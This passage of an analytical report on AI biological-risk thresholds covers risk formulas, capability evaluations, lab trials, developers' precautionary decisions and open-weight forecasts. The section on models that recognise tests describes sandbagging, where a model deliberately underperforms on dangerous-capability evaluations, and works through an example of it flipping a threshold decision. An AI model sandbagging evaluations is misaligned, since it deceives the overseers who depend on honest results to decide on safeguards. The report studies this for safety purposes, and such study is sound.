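where each r is the chance of succeeding by one route. Suppose that the second stage of the invented attack has three routes, each with a chance of 0.2. The attacker's chance of getting through is then 0.49, not 0.2, and the chance of completing the whole attack without AI rises from 0.0018 to 0.0044. Closing one route completely would lower the chance at that stage only to 0.36.

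This calculation assumes that the routes fail independently and that the attacker can try them all. If the same lack of skill defeats an attacker on every route, the extra routes add little. Murray and colleagues separately treat the case where choosing one route rules out the others, for instance because a second try would risk exposure.

Anterola and colleagues think that two of the six stages in their model of a biological attack can each be completed by more than one route, so a single figure for either stage would understate the risk. They admit that this judgement is contested and that the answer probably depends on the attacker, because a well-funded team can try again, while someone working alone may get only one chance.

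### The release multiplier

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor that accounts for the greater exposure from open weights. The factor combines who can get access, how much of the capability they get, how much they can do with it and how often misuse goes undetected, plus an allowance for leaks.

In their cyberattack model, safety filters bring the multiplier down from 1 for a public service to between 0.45 and 0.6, depending on the attacker, and open weights raise it to 2. They have no equivalent figures for biology. Applying the cyber multipliers to the invented models, with 0.6 for the filtered service, gives these added deaths per year:

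| Invented model | Chance of success | Filtered service (× 0.6) | Public service (× 1) | Open weights (× 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first stage certain | 0.0036 | 11 | 18 | 36 |
| B: last three stages each up by half | 0.0061 | 26 | 43 | 86 |

With a limit of 30 added deaths, Model A is acceptable as a public service but not as open weights, and Model B is acceptable only behind filters. A company using this method would therefore need a different capability threshold for each kind of release. In this example, the overall chance of success could reach 0.0048 for a public service but only 0.0033 for open weights.

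A developer can also use the calculation to work out how well its safeguards must work. For Model B, safeguards must cut exposure to 70% of the level for a public service. Anterola and colleagues did the same for cyberattacks with a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and found that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. The researchers offer that figure as a target for auditors and do not claim that any company's safeguards achieve it.

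Their multipliers are judgements not based on measurements, but the pattern is plausible. For a service open only to vetted users, they set the multiplier at 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for state-level ones, who can more easily pose as legitimate customers. Open weights are therefore 2,000 times as exposed as a vetted service to the least skilled attackers, but only about 22 times as exposed to state-level ones. If biology is similar, vetting customers reduces the risks behind the lower threshold far more than those behind the upper one.

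An annual multiplier also leaves out the fact that nobody can recall open weights. If a company withdrew Model A from its public service after a year, the model would have added 18 expected deaths. Released as open weights, it would add 36 expected deaths every year until better tools overtook it.

### Applying the method to biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the six steps to the lower biological thresholds in July 2026 but did not reach a number they were willing to defend. They concentrated on the chance of success and gave no values for the attempts per year or the harm per success.

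Even for that, they could not find a suitable test. Following Murray and colleagues, they wanted one that models had not already mastered, that other researchers accepted and that was clearly relevant to the risk. They also wanted it to cover the whole attack. Cybersecurity has a test close to this, in which a model tries to take over a simulated corporate network from start to finish. In biology, the widely accepted tests mostly cover the early stages, and the trials that come closest to covering the whole attack are Anthropic's own, which outsiders cannot repeat. Nobody has published a set of expert estimates that covers a whole biological attack stage by stage, starts from a stated baseline and has support across companies.

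They therefore specified a common minimum threshold, or floor, with values for others to fill in later. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage and give a range for each estimate. A simulation would combine these estimates into ratios, each the chance of a successful attack with the model divided by the chance without it. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of these ratios exceeded a figure registered in advance, perhaps two, and if the uplift came mainly from three stages where the barriers are physical or depend on practical skill.

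Using the 90th percentile makes the floor cautious. A model crosses it if more than one simulation in ten gives a ratio above two, even if the experts' best guess is well below that. Wide disagreement among the experts can therefore be enough to make a model cross the floor, which gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence.

The ratio is a weaker choice because doubling a chance of one in a million is much less serious than doubling a chance of one in a hundred. Koessler and colleagues wanted absolute increases for this reason. Anterola and colleagues had little alternative without figures for attempts and harm, but their floor is no longer linked to any tolerable number of deaths.

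Restricting the uplift to the hard stages is also difficult to justify from the formula. Anterola and colleagues argue that models have already reached the ceiling at two stages that depend more on information, so further gains there would leave the overall chance unchanged. But the help models already give at those stages still counts when the comparison is with an attacker who has no AI, as Model A showed. The restriction makes more sense as a way to detect new danger, since a floor that counted the early stages might no longer distinguish one new model from another. Even then, excluding both stages is odd, because Anterola and colleagues report elsewhere that scores on tests of one of them are still rising.

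They warn that the hard stages may become easier as design tools improve and laboratories automate, and would watch for a sustained rise in the estimates for those stages. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on the missing expert estimates. SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues developed the six steps, leads the consortium's risk modelling.

### Estimating without past attacks

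The most obvious objection is that there is almost no data to calibrate the formula, because hardly anyone has carried out a sophisticated biological attack in modern times. Anterola and colleagues consider this a difference in kind from cybersecurity, where analysts can check their estimates against records of real attacks. In biology, nobody has observed how often people attempt such attacks, how likely they are to complete one, or how much harm would follow.

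Murray and colleagues reply, correctly, that the absence of recent attacks is evidence because it puts an upper limit on the risk. However, the limit is loose. If the annual chance of a successful attack were 10%, 30 quiet years in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so they would be good evidence against a figure that high. The invented attack succeeds about once in 1,100 years without AI and once in 330 years with Model B. Thirty quiet years are likely at either rate, so they can't be used to distinguish the two. A quiet period before a new model's release also puts no limit on the risk afterwards.

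Estimates for single stages are easier to test. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before cybersecurity trials that compare people working with and without AI, then check the predictions against the results. The same approach in biology, using harmless stand-in tasks, could test some of the stage estimates, which are the part of the formula that a model's abilities affect most directly. It would not test the estimates of the number of attempts or the harm per success.

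The rest depends on expert opinion, which nobody can check against events that haven't happened. Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, produced a full estimate for biology, and 11 reviewers arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty. But experts who agree may share the same mistake, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. In one check on their process, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 estimates to review, having deliberately falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three. The result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one reviewer in a field with plenty of data, and it doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

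Cybersecurity also gives an idea of how large the errors can be. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of the same cyberattack in two ways. They got 0.084 by multiplying experts' figures for each stage and 0.60 from a model's results on the simulated network, about a sevenfold difference. An error of that size could mean that Model A adds anywhere from 3 to 126 deaths a year, and the limit of 30 is well inside that range.

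With errors this large, the formula can't settle a close decision alone, which is why Koessler and colleagues would use it only to inform the threshold. But a company that sets its threshold at "significantly help" has made the same guesses without stating them. When the figures are explicit, critics can replace one and see whether the decision changes, and evaluators can see which stage is most worth measuring next.

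Explicit figures also give a developer a reason to keep its estimates low. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or assigning each stage to different people so that nobody can control the total. Murray and colleagues instead keep the same experts throughout, partly because estimating one stage helps with the next. They also warn that people estimating narrow parts of an attack may each imagine a different attack, so that the combined figure doesn't describe any attack that could happen. A single panel that the developer neither chose nor paid would avoid both problems, but Murray and colleagues suspect that few people know both biology and AI well enough to serve on one.

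## Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

Nobody can run a biological attack as an experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, from written questions about virology to weeks of supervised laboratory work with harmless materials. The tests closest to the real task are slow and expensive, usually have few participants, and may not produce results until newer models have come out. The quickest tests cover only a small part of what an attacker would have to do.

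### Knowledge and design tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built with the Center for AI Safety. The questions concern practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten. Experts averaged about 22% when given 15 to 30 minutes per question and allowed to consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

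Leading models passed that mark long ago. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o, which they date to August 2024, at about 30% and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about 52%. Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 system card. The company still calls a score notable if it matches the expert average, but that standard no longer distinguishes between leading models. Small differences in score don't mean much either. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on Anthropic's old version of the test, but lost to it by 55% to 59% on the updated version.

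A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner could extract and use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners and models together. The study recruited 57 people new to biology and set them problems from eight collections of biology tasks, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. The ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet, while each of the 47 with a scientific background did one or the other. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

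On the virology test, people without models averaged 5% and people with models averaged 28%, above the expert average. Zhang and colleagues' main result is that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all eight collections, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. A more practised user might therefore get further with the same model. The novices were also overconfident: when those with models said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, that overconfidence could waste weeks of work, which a few lost marks on a test don't reflect.

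Only ten people took the written tests, everyone knew whether they were using AI, and a few found some of the questions online. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

Several older tests are no longer informative because models do so well on them. OpenAI acknowledges this about its long written questions on biological threats. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, but *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a range of 0.79 to 1.00 for the models compared there. A newer and generally stronger model can evidently score lower than an older one, so these tasks can no longer show whether the danger is growing. Anthropic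 also plans to drop an automated DNA design test because the grading may reject designs that would work and pass some that wouldn't.

For the upper threshold, Anthropic uses design problems with unpublished data, so that a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In one, the model studies a small set of measured RNA sequences, predicts how others will perform and then designs new ones. Mythos 5.1's predictions scored above the 90th percentile of 57 leading practitioners in the US. Anthropic describes the skill as necessary but insufficient for designing dangerous sequences, so a low score would be reassuring, but a high score would not show that a model can design them. MCNAIR suspects that the test understates the model's ability because, by its estimate, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

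### Plans and protocols

In planning studies, participants write a plan for an attack, or for a large part of one, and experts grade it. RAND, an American research organisation, published an early study of this kind in 2024. As Anterola and colleagues report, it found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans written with a language model and plans written with only the internet. The models had ordinary safeguards and refused some requests, so the study partly measured the safeguards.

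OpenAI ran a similar study that January with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, and gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

Few developers have run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups used the internet alone and others used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can shift the average.

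Anthropic has also run trials with experts. It divides the average score of people who had the model by the average score of people who didn't, and set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning sign. According to Anterola and colleagues, the ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor and found it made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later dip could be noise.

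These ratios are easy to match with the wrong decision. Anterola and colleagues list the 1.82 beside Anthropic's May 2025 decision on the lower threshold, but the trial Anthropic reported then was the acquisition exercise. The virology trial appears in Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.5, among the tests for what was then the upper tier. The two ratios therefore seem to describe help to experts, and they shouldn't be compared with results for novices.

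A ratio of scores also differs from uplift as thresholds define it. If a plan gets 60 marks instead of 30 but still contains an error that would make it fail, its chance of success is still zero. In the virology trial, for example, average scores ran from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent, a ratio of about 2.5. If that comparison is equivalent to the earlier ones, it is well above the warning level. But people working with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures each, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6. In a separate trial with a catastrophic scenario, nobody produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable, according to *CB Threat Models*, from the same outside summary. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2.

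For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mainly on specialists who developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. The specialists also found errors of scale, guessed figures and unfounded optimism. The model corrected these readily if someone challenged it, but people who didn't know what to challenge carried the errors forward.

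MCNAIR agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably hasn't crossed CB-2. But it notes that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, and it finds no sign that Anthropic asked an outside body to check it. When one of three chemists gives a model a score of 0 and the other two find it comparable to an expert, a slightly different panel could have produced a different result.

Anthropic also ran a harmless test of whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, which is the question in CB-2's new wording. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist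 teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

This is probably the least reassuring of the results for Mythos 5.1. The exercise had only five teams, none of which worked without the model, and they produced plans on paper, which are far from a working defence. But it comes closer than any of the scored tests to what CB-2 now describes, and the model made up for much of what the missing specialists would have contributed.

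### The laboratory trial

Until 2026, public studies of AI help with hands-on biology were rare, and they either had ten or fewer participants or were short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates and all with very little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The five tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions beyond safety training.

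The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models, relative to the internet group's, runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's observed rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

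The group with models did better on most of the other measures. In that group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of those without models, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

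A ratio of 1.4 at each of three stages in a row would make passing all three 2.7 times as likely, but the trial doesn't show that gains multiply in this way. For the core sequence as a whole, the pooled model gave a ratio of 1.32, with a range that also included no effect.

The trial was easier than the real task in that participants had a fully stocked laboratory and didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in that they had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could spend months on both. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, or any laboratory trial of what experts gain from AI.

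### Why the results disagree

Zhang's and Hong's groups studied similar people using some of the same models. Models raised novices' scores on the virology test more than fivefold, but didn't raise their completion rate in the laboratory. This is partly because experts wrote the test questions, so each one already describes the problem in the right technical terms and a novice can copy it into a chatbot. In the laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out how to describe it and recognise a bad answer.

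Some of the knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups in Hong's study rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to AI models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

How a test is scored also matters, because a model that is right about most things will score well, but a single wrong material can ruin weeks of laboratory work. In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than participants without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

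Lack of skill with AI is a possible explanation, because Zhang's novices did worse than the models alone and 40% of Hong's model group never uploaded an image. But there is no evidence that using the models more would have helped, since heavier use did not predict success in growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check.

The results may also disagree less than they seem to. Hong's confidence interval includes more than a doubling of success, so the trial doesn't contradict a real effect of that size. But it does show that, at least for these novices and these models, we can't infer laboratory success directly from a test score.

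The lower threshold concerns people who make and use weapons, so laboratory evidence should count for more than test scores, but it arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, when Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The contents of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 list only automated tests for biology. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 5*, considers that model less worrying in biology than its general ability would suggest, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Skipping the trial was probably reasonable in that case. It becomes risky if a company does it several times in a row, because each model may look only slightly better than the last while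 the total gain since the last human trial grows large.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities might refuse, give vague answers or make deliberate mistakes, which researchers call sandbagging. Anterola and colleagues report that recent system cards show that models are getting better at recognising evaluations. They suggest that this could explain why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5, in which case the apparent decline would not show that it was less capable.

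Evaluators can avoid ordinary refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic did this in its human trials and its lower-threshold tests of Mythos 5.1, but even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

If a result is close to the warning level, a model that holds back even slightly can change which side it falls on. Suppose, with invented figures, that people without the model average 30 marks and people with it average 57, a ratio of 1.9. If the model deliberately gave useless answers to one request in ten, and marks are proportional to the number of useful answers, the true average would be about 63 and the ratio 2.1. The company would then record a result below its warning level of 2 when the model's true result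 is above it.

Sandbagging can only lower a score, so a high score is still good evidence of ability even if the model knew it was being tested. Low scores become harder to trust, and a company needs low scores to show that a model is safe. High scores can also mislead if the model saw the questions in training, which is one reason for Anthropic to use unpublished data in its design tests.

### No test covers everything

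No evaluation yet leaves room for higher scores, is used across companies and covers the whole attack, which is partly why Anterola and colleagues could not quantify their biological floor. The table shows where each evaluation falls short. It also includes the later results for Mythos 5.1 and Hong's trial.

| Instrument | Can scores still rise? | Do companies share it? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
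| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Practical knowledge, mainly for one stage |
| OpenAI's long questions on biological threats | No | Partly; OpenAI built them with outside experts | Early planning |
| OpenAI's laboratory troubleshooting test | Yes, when introduced in 2025 | No | Practical problems at two stages |
| Anthropic's sequence design test | A little | No | An early part of design |
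| Anthropic's trials with experts | Yes | No | Most of an attack, but only as written plans |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Yes | Independent researchers ran it once | Hands-on work in the middle stages |

The gap will be hard to close. Testing a whole attack would require people to carry it out, so evaluators have to test harmless parts of it and infer the rest. Companies could share their tests more widely, but the more people who see the questions, the more likely the answers are to end up in a model's training data. An independent body that kept the questions private and tested every company's models could reduce that risk.

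Each company uses judgement to combine its mixed evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more formal way to decide whether uplift exceeds a threshold, but companies have not yet agreed on a common method.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Because the evidence is so uncertain, a company's decision often depends on the burden of proof. The company must show that a model has crossed the threshold to rule it in, or that it hasn't to rule it out. If the company can show neither, a precautionary trigger determines how it treats the model.

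Suppose a company had set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of completing Hong's core tasks. The trial, which recorded nine successes in total, couldn't establish whether the models of mid-2025 crossed it. Fewer people succeeded with the models than without them, but the confidence interval included a doubling. Given this result, a company that waited for proof of danger would have released the models as usual, while a company that wanted proof of safety would have added safeguards.

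Requiring safeguards only after proof of danger also rewards poor testing. A developer that runs a small trial, or lets the model refuse half the questions, will rarely find convincing evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer must keep the safeguards until it rules out the danger, it has a reason to pay for a better trial.

The first major precautionary decision came in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out the uplift covered by its lower threshold, then part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. In June, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach High, and in July it applied that label to ChatGPT agent. Anterola and colleagues record most later decisions up to April 2026.

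| Date | Model | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Treated the lower threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated the model as High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated the model as High without "definitive evidence" |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Judged that the model had not reached CBRN uplift level 1 |
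| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept the lower-threshold safeguards; found the upper threshold harder to rule out |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Kept the model at High; described biological uplift as "modest" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Treated CB-1 as crossed, but not CB-2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated CB-1 as crossed, but not CB-2, with much less certainty |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated CB-1 as crossed, but not CB-2 |

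OpenAI used firmer language for a specialised model trained from GPT-5.5. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, its system card, reports that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. That reads more like a finding that the model reached the High threshold than a precautionary classification, although one sentence in a summary may not signal a deliberate change.

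*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, and Anterola and colleagues say the model fell below the company's only biological threshold. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their own leading models as having crossed similar thresholds. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, or Google may have wanted stronger evidence before declaring a crossing. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies have no common test or standard of proof. Google has since added early-warning levels called Tracked Capability Levels, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change.

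When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has crossed its lower threshold, it assumes that the model has. It has so far decided that no model has crossed the upper threshold, CB-2, even as its confidence has fallen. In June 2026, it called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Significant help of that kind was close to how Anthropic had defined a crossing until two weeks earlier.

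As a partial precaution, the company restricted access to sensitive research biology in Mythos 5, and later in Mythos 5.1, while maintaining that neither model had crossed CB-2. This gives some protection where the evidence is unclear, but the company has not said publicly what level of doubt would trigger the full CB-2 response.

A precautionary trigger also tends to leave open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, a company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show they were unnecessary, and Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model with such safeguards has crossed. In April 2026 it admitted doubt about CB-1, and that doubt remained in September.

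In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out the capability, but the capability may have arrived later, and no published test shows when. This uncertainty may not matter much for a closed model with working filters. It matters more to anyone trying to predict when open-weight models will have the same capability, because the prediction needs a starting date.

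## Forecasting when open-weight models will reach a threshold

Closed models have usually reached new abilities first, so a forecast for open-weight models combines estimates of when the first closed model will cross the threshold and the lag before an open-weight model matches it. It helps to make these estimates separately because they can be wrong for different reasons. The crossing date depends on biology tests and on what counts as a crossing, while the lag depends mostly on competition between companies. Researchers have measured the lag for years, but rarely in biology.

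### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast when models will reach a threshold is to extend the trend in past test scores. Leading models scored about 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test in August 2024 and about 52% in April 2026, a gain of roughly 1.1 points a month. Extending that trend gives about 58% for September 2026, which is the score Anthropic reported that month for Claude Mythos 5.1. The close match is partly luck, since the trend is based on only two points and different companies ran the tests.

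Predicting a model's score is easier than predicting when it will reach the lower threshold, because nobody has established which score marks that threshold. If it is 30%, models crossed it in 2024, but if it is 80%, the same trend line puts the crossing in May 2028. Outscoring experts doesn't establish that a model has reached the threshold either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, states that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. Yet in the laboratory trial of summer 2025, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them.

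The upper threshold has no widely shared test with a long record, so forecasters use trends from other fields. One timeline, published online after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, used METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete. GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours. The forecaster assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months, and that the tasks a model completes with 80% success are about a quarter as long. On those assumptions, models would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by about December 2026. The forecaster thought that such a model could help experts with novel biological work, and so put the upper threshold in late 2026, but this inference from software to biology is the weakest part of the forecast.

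The same timeline predicted that the lower threshold would be crossed in late 2025. That looks accurate if a precautionary trigger counts as a crossing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both treating their leading models as over the threshold by August. If a crossing requires proof, the forecast was probably too early, since the firmest finding so far, on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, came in 2026.

The upper-threshold forecast is harder to score because the wording of CB-2 has changed. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 might have counted as a crossing, six months sooner than forecast. Under the current wording, no developer has declared a crossing. Because a company can change the answer by rewriting its policy, a forecast needs to name the test result or decision that will settle it.

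### Asking experts

A panel of experts can consider factors that trend lines omit, such as whether a high score would matter in practice. The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Institute questioned 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

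The Institute asked experts for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if models passed certain tests in early 2026. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Even at the minimum of 100,000 deaths, the increase amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

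Most participants thought models would not match the top team until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then compared models with such teams and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached a second milestone, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. The experts had expected models to reach most of the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040.

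The experts' estimate of the risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition has come true. They gave that figure when they thought such a model was years away, and they may have imagined one that was better at everything else too. A later survey suggests that estimates didn't simply jump to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 had matched the top team. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, and three-quarters of them answered 1% or less. The comparison is rough because this was a different panel with a larger share of superforecasters.

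Parry and colleagues mainly wanted predictions for the laboratory trial that Hong's group ran. This time the forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated how many novices would succeed. They expected 27% of novices with models to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. They expected 12% of novices with only the internet to do so, and 6.6% did. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with models and 30% with only the internet, while the superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so this ranking might not hold in larger ones.

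Experts in the two surveys expected models to take longer than they did to do well on a written test, but overestimated how much models would help a beginner in the lab. Moving all their dates earlier would therefore not reliably correct their forecasts. A date for the lower threshold could be too early or too late, depending on whether the threshold tracks test scores or help to beginners.

After seeing the trial results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the rate without models stayed near 5%, the 2030 figure would be about double that, and people would disagree about whether this was significant uplift. We also may not learn much from one repeat, because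 with 77 people in a group and a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would push the result below 4% or above 10% about a third of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With two measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. The first measure was mandatory screening of customers and orders by DNA synthesis companies. The second combined a requirement that the most capable models stay closed with protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The 0.4% is a forecast for a world where nobody publishes the weights of a leading model, although people often cite it as evidence that safeguards work.

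### How long open-weight models take to follow

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) measured this in *How far behind is open-source AI?* using a general index of ability. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 and was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The best closed model scored 60 by then, and the lag at that score might be longer.

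Researchers can only measure lags for capability levels that open-weight models have already reached. Any average lag therefore leaves out the levels that are proving hardest to copy, and so tends to be too short.

The usual source for general ability is the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the leading open-weight models since January 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

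The most careful work on a dangerous capability is about hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated attacks. AISI trusts the second figure less because it comes from only a few simulations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a newer estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

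| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025, using outside data | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
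| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests, which any developer can train towards, with results on private ones, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, its four-month gap would be closer to eight months. Part of the difference may arise because some private testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies whose versions perform worse than the originals.

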